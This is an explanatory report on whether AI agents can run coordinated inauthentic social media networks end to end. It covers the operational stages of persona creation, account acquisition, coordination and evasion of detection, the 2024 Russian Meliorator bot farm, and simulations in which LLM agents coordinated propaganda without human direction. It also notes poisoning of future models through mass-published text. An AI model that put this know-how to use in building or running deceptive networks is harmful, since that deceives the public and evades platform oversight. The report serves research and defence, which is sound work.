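# Can AI agents run coordinated inauthentic networks end to end?

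## What a coordinated inauthentic network is and what running one involves

A coordinated inauthentic network is a set of social media accounts that pose as independent people while working for one hidden operator. Governments, political campaigners and firms that sell the service all run such networks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly reports on the networks it removes. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), these networks have targeted at least 135 countries and have come from 81, most often from Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). Every network in that report used generative AI in some form, though the simplest cases used it only to make a profile photo.

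It is harder to say whether AI could do the rest of the work, and the answer depends on what agents can do. An agent is a language model that has tools, memory and a goal, and takes many steps without a prompt for each.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example of such a network. An operator creates a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of a country, and for a week they all post in support of the same political view. Each account presents a persona, an invented person with a name, a history, opinions and a style of writing. Someone who comes across a dozen of the accounts sees a dozen citizens who happen to agree, with no visible sign that one operator runs them all.

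### Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is the platforms' term for accounts working together while deceiving others about who they are or who runs them. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) defined it by deception about identity and purpose. The current policy, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies when false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The policy applies regardless of what the accounts post, so a network that published only true statements could still break it.

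An influence operation is an organized effort to shape opinion or politics, and this report is concerned with those that hide their source. The term overlaps with "coordinated inauthentic network," but each covers cases the other doesn't. Fake accounts that promote a commercial brand can meet Meta's current definition even when no politics is involved. A radio station that passes off a foreign government's script as local reporting is running an influence operation without using fake accounts.

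### The eight stages

Running a network takes eight kinds of work, listed below in their natural order for a new network. In an established network, most of them happen at the same time.

1. **Design personas.** The operator invents the people. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 included an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian satirical cartoonist, as Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) recounts.
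2. **Obtain accounts.** Each persona needs an account, which the operator registers, buys or steals. Registration usually demands an email address or a phone number.
3. **Warm up and maintain them.** Warm-up is a period of ordinary-looking activity before an account joins a campaign. Maintenance continues afterwards: the Iranian network kept mixing general news and non-political posts in with its messages.
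4. **Produce content.** This covers posts, comments, images and video, in the language and manner of the audience.
5. **Coordinate the accounts.** Someone or something decides which account posts, when, and which others respond. The Iranian network had "creators", which wrote original posts, and a larger ring of "amplifiers", which commented on and shared them.
6. **Seed groups and threads.** Seeding means placing a message in a group or thread so that real members carry it further. In 2020 operators at Russia's Internet Research Agency shared links from a fake news site, PeaceData, in Facebook groups whose politics suited them.
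7. **Measure results and adapt.** The same agency tracked the size of American social media groups and the average number of comments on a post. One Russian campaign in Meta's latest report went further and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed a Kremlin envoy positively, while it was promoting favorable articles about him.
8. **Replace lost accounts.** After Twitter removed a persona of the Chinese operation Spamouflage, its operators took over existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced the new account to readers.

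*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), the source of the PeaceData and Spamouflage cases, gives investigators a more detailed model. It divides online operations into ten phases, from acquiring assets to "enabling longevity", which means surviving a takedown. The model covers scams and espionage as well as influence operations, so it includes a phase for breaking into other people's accounts. It also treats testing platform defenses and evading detection as separate phases, whereas the eight stages include that work in getting, keeping and replacing accounts. The model has no separate phase for measuring results. Nimmo and Hutchins include only conduct that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and much of an operator's measurement happens out of sight. The omission matters for autonomy because a person has to measure the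 results if the network can't.

Nimmo and Hutchins add that not every operation goes through every phase, and the same is true of the eight stages. Since late 2024, Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent campaign, has prioritized output over building personas, and it builds no audience on Meta's platforms. An agent that managed only half of the stages could therefore still reproduce a cruder campaign, and one that covered all eight would be doing more than some well-funded human teams do.

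### The Russian bot farm of 2024

Automation of this work predates today's agents. On July 9, 2024, the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X that Russian actors had run under fictitious profiles, many posing as Americans, using software called Meliorator. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, describes how the software worked.

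An operator opened a control panel and chose an archetype for a new persona. The software filled in any details the operator had left blank, including location, political ideology and biography, and added a profile photo. It then registered the persona on X and completed X's email verification. The panel also had automated scenarios, which were sets of actions such as liking, reposting and commenting that the software could carry out for one persona or a whole group. The software could also log accounts in and create a new registration for a persona.

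Some of the accounts had full profiles and did most of the posting, while others had almost no profile and were used to "like" content already in circulation. The most convincing accounts used data collected from the web, gained followers by being very active, and repeated the other accounts' claims. The Iranian network of 2025 divided the work between creators and amplifiers in much the same way.

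People did the rest of the work, which was substantial. According to the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of the software. Others built it and began buying the infrastructure in April 2022 while hiding their identities and locations. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organization with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members had access to the bot farm and used it to promote messages that served the Russian government. For instance, an account supposedly belonging to a Minneapolis resident posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had liberated them.

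The software did the least on tasks that required judgment. It could answer direct messages but generally avoided them so that it would seldom have to respond in real time. The FBI's list of its capabilities includes posting, following and commenting, but nothing like checking the results and adjusting its approach.

The accounts got past X's email verification, but X had identified and suspended a significant number of them before the government acted, and it suspended the rest afterwards. The network's registrations were a weak point because they relied on two domains, both of which were seized. VOA, the American international broadcaster, reported that 922 of the 968 accounts had used one domain and 46 the other. RT's press service neither confirmed nor denied the findings. The Justice Department's announcement gives no figure for how many real people the posts reached, so the case is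 good evidence about automation but not about influence.

By 2024 conventional software, with AI as one component, could already invent personas, register accounts and make them act together. A 2026 report that AI "creates fake people and posts for them" therefore adds little. The newer claim would be that a model decides what the accounts do next, talks with strangers, and detects what is failing.

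### Four meanings of "end to end"

People who say that AI can run a network end to end may mean any of four things.

The first is coverage, meaning AI does some of the work in all eight stages. A person may still check each result before the next stage begins.

A stronger claim is that no human is needed between stages. A person sets the goal, and the system then creates personas, opens accounts for them, publishes posts and uses the results to make new posts, without anyone approving the move from one stage to the next. A network can require very little labor and still not meet this standard. Meta describes automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention per unit of output", which refers to the effort per comment or post. An operator who spends ten minutes each morning choosing the day's targets adds almost no labor per comment if the network posts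 ten thousand comments, but the network stops if the operator doesn't choose them.

"End to end" can also mean that the network lasts for weeks. Duration matters because several stages hardly exist in a short run. In a single afternoon, there is no time to warm up accounts, personas have little history to contradict, and few accounts are lost and need replacing.

The last meaning is surviving on a platform whose owner is actively looking for the network. This needs its own test because convincing personas offer little protection against detection based on behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which is how Meta says it found its 2026 cases. The Iranian network had 294 Instagram accounts, and its core personas each had a job, a backstory and several matching AI-generated photos, but Meta's automated systems still detected it early in its development.

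A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in the others, and three very different cases could all be reported as AI running propaganda by itself. The Russian bot farm lasted well over a year and its software was involved in most of the stages, but people chose the archetypes and the messages. Suppose instead that a researcher gives agents a goal on a simulated platform and leaves them to run for an hour. No human intervenes between the stages, but nobody has had to obtain a real account, and no investigator is trying to remove it. Or suppose that an agent writes for a single purchased account on a real platform for two months without losing it. That would be evidence about duration and, to a degree, survival, but not about whether the agent could have built a network.

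In the full sense, running a coordinated inauthentic network end to end means that agents carry out every stage on a live platform over time, and people only set the goal.

### Four levels of AI involvement

Two networks that cover the same stages can differ in how much the model decides. Four levels are enough to separate the cases.

At the lowest level of automation, a person asks the model to draft text, such as a biography, a slogan or a translation, and does everything else by hand.

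In a pipeline, fixed software calls a model for set tasks in a set order, and the model does not choose what comes next. An influence-for-hire operation in Israel that Meta removed in 2026 seems to have worked this way. It connected an AI provider's service to clusters of fake accounts, which mass-produced comments that fit the posts they appeared under. The network had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Meta's description does not indicate that the model picked the targets or the strategy, although output on that scale looks autonomous from outside. Meliorator is either a pipeline or something simpler, because the public documents do not establish that a language model wrote its posts.

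At the third level, an agent works under human supervision. It chooses and carries out its own steps, while a person approves the important ones or intervenes when something goes wrong. At the fourth level, people give the agent only a goal and do not return until they want to see the results.

Anthropic describes a similar range in hacking, from conversational help with malware, through operations in which a human made each targeting decision, to groups of agents that worked against several victims for hours or days with little supervision. Even when groups of agents did the work, people were still heavily involved in selecting targets and reviewing results. Applying this finding to fake personas would require separate evidence, but it suggests looking for the remaining human work in those same two tasks.

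The level is best judged stage by stage, because it can vary within one network. An agent may write the posts and plan the schedule while a person buys the accounts, and a single label for the whole operation would hide the stage where a person was still needed. That agent has not run the network end to end, and neither has one that works at the fourth level but handles only two stages.

### The Breakout Scale

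Investigators usually use the Breakout Scale to describe whether anyone outside a network noticed it, which none of these distinctions covers. The scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The right-hand column applies it to the hundred fake citizens.

| Category | Condition | What it would take |
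|---|---|---|
| One | The operation spreads within one community on one platform | Supporters of one party share the posts on X |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one | The same supporters also share them on Facebook |
| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms | Parents' groups and football fans take them up on both sites |
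| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media | A newspaper quotes one of the "citizens" |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament repeats the claim |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | A ministry changes a rule because of it |

Nimmo wanted a measure that researchers could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. Follower counts would be a worse guide. About 41,000 accounts followed the Iranian network's Instagram accounts, but Meta judged that the network had not built an authentic audience. The top category is an odd mixture because, as worded, it includes an operation that calls for violence even if hardly anyone has seen the call.

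The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads and was not designed to show whether it changed anyone's mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the behavior of the people targeted. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* notes that "impact" can refer to online reach, real-world outcomes or shifts in attitudes and behavior, and the scale mostly concerns reach. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets the strictest standard, defining influence as a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and it treats platform metrics as at best a step towards estimating that change. Claims about persuasion should meet this standard, but takedown reports rarely come close because they have no comparison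 group.

Some operations do not seek wide exposure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral and misses those that work by building relationships and settling into a community. A persona that spends three months earning the trust of forty people in a local group might never leave Category One. Such patient conversation costs much less with a language model than with human staff, so the scale misses the kind of operation where agents could make the most difference.

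The categories also don't measure how much of the work a machine did. Anthropic put one Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a local FM station broadcast its content daily. A person had directed that operation's output throughout. A network of agents that ran for months without human direction would stay at the bottom of the scale if no real person ever read its content.

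## Three answers to the question and where they part

Researchers who study these networks give three main answers to whether agents can run one. Some say agents can already do it. Others say people still run the networks and AI only speeds up their work. A third answer is that autonomy matters less than effect, because a network that nobody notices does little harm, whoever or whatever runs it. These answers are compatible, since the first concerns what agents could do, the second what operators do now, and the third what the operations achieve.

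### Agents can already do it

The fullest case comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* whose 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memory, and they coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They operate with minimal human oversight and can work across platforms.

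For comparison, the article describes a network run by people, the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the case shows the limits of a human staff, which costs money and can only post so fast and try so many variations of a message. They don't attribute the results entirely to technical shortcomings, though, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

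If agents needed little oversight, one operator could run thousands of personas, each adapting to its surroundings and periodically syncing with a central node. Older automation also saved labor, but it relied on rigid scripts and manual scheduling, so someone had to anticipate what the accounts would need to do. Adaptive agents can respond to events nobody planned for. With enough data, a swarm might also run millions of small A/B tests to compare versions of a message, and spread the most effective ones far faster than a human team could.

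Varied content is meant to defeat detection. Investigators generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, which is how they caught earlier bots that pasted the same text. Agents could give each persona its own slang, photographs and posting rhythm while all of them pushed the same claim. Memory matters more over months, because a persona that remembers its conversations can become a regular in a community and gradually shift the discussion there. Working across platforms, which the article covers only briefly, has fairly clear advantages. Each company sees only its own part of the network, and a reader who meets the same claim on two sites has more reason to think it is widely held.

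Running a network takes more than one of these abilities, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining them. In their view, a system of many agents with text generation, memory and planning could achieve effects that human-intensive operations can't match in speed or cost. One harm they describe, "synthetic consensus", needs most of the abilities at once. Agents post a claim in many separate communities and like one another's posts, until people who normally disagree seem to have independently reached the same view. Since people often follow what their peers appear to think, this could shift opinion even if no agent wins an argument.

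The article reports no experiment and calls these routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms reward coordinated messaging. Luca Luceri, a researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was more definite when he told Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*: "This is not a future threat: It's already technically possible." He says older bots amplify content in ways a human operator defined in advance, whereas generative agents can organize the campaign themselves and write content that appeals to particular groups.

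Luceri based this on a simulation in which agents coordinated on an imitation of X, a limit he acknowledges. He also said that campaigns "could soon be fully automated". For now, he claims only that agents can coordinate, amplify one another and push a shared story without human control. That covers perhaps three of the eight stages (producing content, coordinating accounts and, to some extent, adapting to results) and leaves out obtaining accounts.

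### People still run the networks

Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and joined OpenAI in 2024, argued that year that getting posts in front of people outside the network is harder than producing them. Distribution takes accounts that avoid removal, an audience or access to someone else's, and a reason for strangers to pay attention. A language model makes posts very easy to produce, which helps an operator who was short of good posts, but not one who already had plenty that went unread.

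OpenAI's more recent reports fit this argument. After two years of publishing them, the company concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that threat actors typically combine AI with more traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. In these operations, people coordinate the work and use the model as one of several tools.

A network that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" operated at the lowest level of automation, where a team requests text from a model and posts it, however much text it requests. Its operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and campaigned against building data centers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for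 posts in English and Chinese, and used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

Sometimes the model is not the main source of text, since an operator who can copy articles for free gains little by having a model write them. In 2026, OpenAI disrupted an influence campaign linked to Russia that appeared to center on a website called the International Burke Institute. The site claimed to be an "expert community" with a street address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI stopped social media content that promoted the site. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

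This evidence is limited because OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own models, and an operator who wants agents to work unsupervised has good reason to avoid them. Operators can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines and remove the safeguards. OpenAI's cases may therefore show people in charge partly because the most automated networks use other models.

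Nimmo's argument also predates the current generation of agents. In 2024 operators mostly used models to generate text, so using AI mostly meant producing content. An agent that opens a browser, joins a group and answers its members is doing distribution, though perhaps badly. The argument is therefore a reason to examine distribution, but it can't establish that agents will fail at it.

An operation may involve people it doesn't need. For example, a government client may insist on approving messages, or a contractor may bill for staff. The networks that OpenAI describes are therefore good evidence of how operators work now, but weaker evidence of what agents could do for an operator willing to hand over control.

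### Autonomy matters less than effect

Renée DiResta analyzed platform takedowns for years at the Stanford Internet Observatory. The title of her October essay, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), names three things that a claim about AI propaganda could be about. Production concerns the campaigns themselves, and generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. Persuasion concerns whether they influence public opinion, which remains an open question. Power, in the ordinary sense of the word, differs from both, because a campaign might change some minds without affecting any decision, or help its sponsor without changing any minds.

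On this view, a demonstration that agents can run a network is evidence about production. As DiResta put it a month earlier, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Her example, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (2026), is six networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. Twitter had connected three to China and three to Iran. Together they produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. A few posts did spread widely, and the most successful drew 31,303 engagements. Twitter released this data about a month before ChatGPT came out, so the networks clearly had plenty of content without it.

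The same gap appeared in August 2026, when X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. Only about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta reports that Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity, found that the network had essentially no audience. Even if agents had opened and run every account without help, which would have been a striking technical result, hardly anyone would have read the posts. The Iranian operation STORM-2035 did little better in 2025. OpenAI found that its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and placed the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale.

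These results are harder to explain now that models persuade so well in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. AI models moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but qualifies it with "probably". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects turning ability into influence to be the harder part.

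The setting is probably part of the explanation. Study participants have agreed to have a conversation, while a persona on Instagram first has to get a stranger to reply. This is Nimmo's distribution problem again, so results from persuasion experiments are of little use for judging fake accounts that have not yet found someone to talk to.

Still, impact is not always low. An Iran-linked operation that Meta removed in August 2026 had about 79,400 followers across its Instagram meme accounts. Meta estimated its reach as "moderate", and a spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

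Researchers also disagree about what counts as an effect. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren discuss Russian operations, which now mostly try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. The Clemson team tracked fabricated stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. A story that many people search for has changed what people talk about, even if they all decide it is false.

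Other effects wouldn't show up in engagement figures either. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of harassment, in which thousands of personas might drive a journalist out of public life without getting a single like from a stranger. They also describe "LLM grooming", in which operators fill the web with text so that future language models learn from it. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites seems to do this already. It repeats its articles across hundreds of domains but has few human visitors, so it would look like a failure if judged by its readership.

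DiResta thinks platforms should still remove failed networks before they build up legitimacy, and she does not conclude that the public can ignore them. She objects to exaggeration, which does harm of its own. Some politicians inflated X's 200 accounts to 200,000 that were manufacturing opposition to data centers, which gave them a way to dismiss Americans with real concerns about electricity prices and water.

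Setting autonomy aside is a problem because autonomy may change how much effect a network has. Most of the networks above broadcast posts to attract attention. A human team could instead have held long, friendly conversations with thousands of people, but the wages would have been enormous. If agents can do that work unsupervised, the poor record of past networks is a less reliable guide to future ones.

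### From separate abilities to a working network

The claim that agents can already run a network relies heavily on the inference that they can do the whole job because they can do each part of it. There are several reasons to doubt that inference.

If an agent completes each of the eight stages successfully nine times in ten, and failures at different stages are independent, it gets through all eight about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Failure also becomes more likely the longer the operation runs. An agent with a 99% chance of getting through any given day without human help has only about a 55% chance of getting through 60 days in a row. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how an agent could do well in a test of any one stage and still need human help every few months.

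The stages also conflict with one another. Accounts must agree to create an appearance of consensus but differ to avoid detection. Ballon reports that the USC researchers advise platforms to examine how accounts behave together, because coordination remains detectable even when each post looks organic. An agent that scored highly on coordination alone might therefore be the easiest to catch. Similarly, opening accounts quickly helps a network grow but may draw attention to it.

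Feedback is also less reliable on a real platform than in an experiment, where the researcher usually defines success and records it accurately. On a platform, an agent sees a count of likes, some of which may come from the network's own accounts. If it optimizes for that count, it could spend months getting better at attracting likes from those accounts rather than from real users. If the count falls, the posts may have become dull or the platform may have started to suppress them, and the two problems need different remedies.

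The research cited in the *Science* article shows the same gap. The article cites a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, in which 25 agents followed daily routines in a simulated town, as evidence for the fusion of reasoning, memory and planning. It cites a 2017 study by Shirado and Christakis, in which bots helped groups of people solve a coloring puzzle, as evidence for the power of decentralized agents. Both results are real, but they are about components, and nobody in either study was trying to find and remove the agents.

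*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes a more direct test, in which Anthropic evaluated whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could run a campaign autonomously from start to finish. The model was more capable than its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps. It couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself or coordinate the delivery of content. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the result is not a reliable guide to the best agents today. It does show that a model can be good at writing and persuading without being able to run the operation.

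Defenders of the inference can reasonably reply to the arithmetic that a network can tolerate failure. If the agent in the example notices each failed stage and tries once more, its success rate per stage rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all eight rises from 43% to 92%. Failures are unusually easy to recover from in propaganda, because an operator can abandon a suspended account and open another.

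Retrying works only when accounts fail independently. The Russian bot farm of 2024 relied on two domains, so investigators who found those domains found the whole network, and retries by individual accounts would not have helped. Whether agents avoid such shared weaknesses, or notice them in time, matters more than how often a single registration succeeds.

Defenders can also point out that an agent could use software like the bot farm's as a tool and make the decisions that people used to make. This would make the task considerably easier for the agent, although someone has to build the software and keep it working when platforms change their defenses.

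Agents can run the whole process in simulation. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) runs complete campaigns, from planning to adaptation, on an artificial platform with up to 100,000 agents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, because defenders can't see how real swarms make decisions. That is a fair argument for building simulations, but a simulation can include only the defenses its designers thought of, so success there is weak evidence that a network would survive on Facebook.

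The lead author's later work is more cautious about the present than the phrase "already possible" suggests. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reports no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, although the components were advancing rapidly and becoming easier to obtain. The paper also distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted content production and from centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, so many operations that news reports might call swarms would not qualify. The most defensible version of the claim is that the parts exist and nothing known prevents an operator from combining them.

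### Four questions that divide the answers

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. Does coordination need human direction? Luceri's simulated agents managed without it, while the networks in OpenAI's reports had teams of people behind them. The most telling evidence would be a record of who chose the targets and who decided to change course.

2. Can agents get and keep accounts? Simulations usually supply the accounts, and AI labs see prompts more readily than registrations, so neither of the main bodies of evidence says much about this. If an operator has to buy the accounts, the network may be just as harmful, but it falls short of end to end.

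3. Has it happened on real platforms? American officials say that it has, according to Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a *New York Times* report that appeared three weeks before Schroeder and Lutscher's paper found no clear evidence of it at scale. Both could be right if the campaigns were small or if people still intervened at important moments.

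4. Do the networks reach real people? The record so far mostly supports DiResta, but nearly all of it comes from networks that people directed and investigators caught. If agents that run for months reach no more people than those networks did, autonomy will mainly have made failure cheaper. If they become trusted members of groups that human operators never had time to join, then the question of autonomy and the question of effect will turn out to be closely linked.

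## What agents have done on simulated platforms

In two 2026 studies, researchers had groups of agents run influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms. The first, by a team from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples and Northwestern University, is the simulation behind Luceri's claim that agents can already coordinate propaganda. In the second, IO Factory, agents took a campaign from planning to adaptation. In both, the agents worked together without a person choosing their posts. They also had free accounts, no moderators to avoid and a simulated audience.

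### The USC experiment

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, prompted to act as state-sponsored operators and promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 American election. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. At each step an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of the rest. It could then post, reply, re-share or stay silent. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

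The three conditions differed in what the campaign agents knew about one another:

- **Common Goal.** Each agent knew the candidate and the hashtag but not which other accounts were on its side.
- **Teammate Awareness.** The prompt also listed the names of the other campaign agents.
- **Collective Decision-Making.** The agents had the names and also held a private discussion every five steps. Each read a summary of recent posts and engagement and made three recommendations. A separate "orchestrator" agent ranked the recommendations by how many agents had made them and sent the top five back to the group.

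Three of the coordination measures describe the network of replies and re-shares among the campaign agents. Density is the share of possible links that exist. For n accounts with m one-way links between them, the standard formula is m / (n(n − 1)). The clustering coefficient measures how often two accounts linked to the same third account are also linked to each other. Reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions.

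The paper defines these measures in words, and its figures don't fit the standard formulas. At a density of 0.90, ten agents would have 81 of the 90 possible one-way links. Only nine links would be missing, so at least 72 of the 81 would have to run both ways, giving a reciprocity of at least 0.89. The paper reports 0.70. Its density figure may count pairs of agents with a link in either direction. The conditions can still be compared with each other, but the densities may not be comparable with those in studies of real networks.

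Two other measures compare what the agents posted and re-shared. The researchers turned each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Posts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated posts score close to 0. Co-retweet similarity applies the same formula to vectors that record which posts each agent re-shared, giving extra weight to posts that few others re-shared. Two agents that re-shared exactly the same posts would score 1. A separate classifier scored how positive the campaign agents' comments to one another were.

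| Measure | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to the agent's own group | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68–0.75 |
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
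| Positivity of comments | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate nearly as much when they know their teammates as when they plan together. This holds for the network measures, where the planning discussions added almost nothing, but less so for what the agents wrote and amplified. Naming teammates accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.05 rise in post similarity and 0.03 of the 0.08 rise in co-retweet similarity. They report even the 0.01 difference as highly significant, but their test counts every pair of posts as separate evidence, so the result is weak evidence that the difference would recur in new runs.

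A larger simulation, with 100 campaign agents among 500 accounts, produced a similar pattern. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting at each of 300 steps, so it acted about 12 times. Density rose from 0.028 under Common Goal to 0.044 with named teammates and 0.048 with discussions. Co-retweet similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40 across the same three conditions. In side experiments with smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fit the context.

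Ordinary users re-shared campaign posts more when the agents coordinated better, from an average of 0.75 times per post under Common Goal to 1.02 when the agents knew their teammates and 1.19 when they planned together. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience became no more diverse. Across the same three conditions, the share of original posts with the campaign hashtag rose from 42% to 47% to 54%. These hashtag and engagement figures are identical to those in the 2025 preprint of *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, which covered three runs per condition, so they may leave out the seven later runs.

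### Why a list of teammates was enough

Much of the coordination was there before the agents knew who their teammates were. Under Common Goal, 83% of the ten campaign agents' re-shares already went to one another, compared with about 18% if they had re-shared other accounts at random. Only the campaign agents knew the hashtag at the start, so it probably helped them find each other. An agent told to amplify the hashtag would look for posts that contained it, and most of those came from its own side.

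An agent with a list of its teammates' names can support their posts even when the hashtag is missing. Each re-share also makes the next one more likely. One agent said it wanted to re-share a post because the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates." Orlando and colleagues describe this as a simple form of social learning, in which agents copy what has worked for their peers. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice, but such copying would produce the dense network that the researchers found. The platform's small size helped, because with 50 accounts and up to 100 recommendations per step, an agent was unlikely to miss its teammates' posts.

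However, the experiment did not test awareness alone, because agents were given their teammates' names together with an order to coordinate. The paper says that the conditions changed only the information available to the agents and that no agent received explicit coordination guidelines, but the Teammate Awareness prompt in its appendix told agents that they "must actively coordinate" with the listed accounts and that "coordination is not optional." Separating the two effects would require another condition that gave agents the names without the order.

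The distinction hardly matters to someone running a network, who can easily add an order to a prompt. The result still shows that ten agents could support one another without a leader, a shared plan or private communication. But the researchers also warn platforms that features which merely reveal who is aligned with whom may be enough to trigger organized behavior. The experiment gives that warning little support, because its prompt included both the names and an order, and a platform feature would reveal only the names.

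### IO Factory

Schroeder built IO Factory with the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who is the paper's first author, and five others. It runs on OASIS, an open-source simulator of sites such as X and Reddit. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted OASIS to study collusion and noted in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* that its default form doesn't support coordinated action by groups of agents. IO Factory adds a campaign organization with two roles. Operator agents use public accounts to post, comment and follow. A manager agent, which has no public account, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance.

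The other accounts are "civilians", simulated users who make up the audience. Each has a persona, a place in the follower network and a score from 0 to 10 on the opinion the campaign is trying to change.

A campaign has ten phases. During reconnaissance, the operators analyze the population, including its opinions and susceptibility. They then work with the manager to draft narratives, each with a core message, emotional hooks and keywords. In the third phase, infrastructure, the operators establish a presence on the platform without posting campaign material. They publish their first campaign posts in the fourth phase, relay them through other accounts in the fifth ("laundering") and bring them into civilians' conversations in the sixth. The seventh phase is heavy amplification. The eighth is quieter, and the system records what civilians have absorbed. In the ninth, adaptation, the manager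 compares the results with the goal and can revise its guidance, send the campaign back to an earlier phase or let it proceed to a final evaluation.

At each step, an operator sees a limited part of the platform, similar to a user's feed. The model picks an action from a permitted set in one call and writes any text in a second. Ordinary software then checks that the current phase allows the action.

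People chose beforehand which opinions to influence and in which direction. They also set the order of the phases, the actions available in each phase and the conditions for leaving it, the civilians' personas, and the rule for how a post changes an opinion. The agents then acted without anyone approving individual actions.

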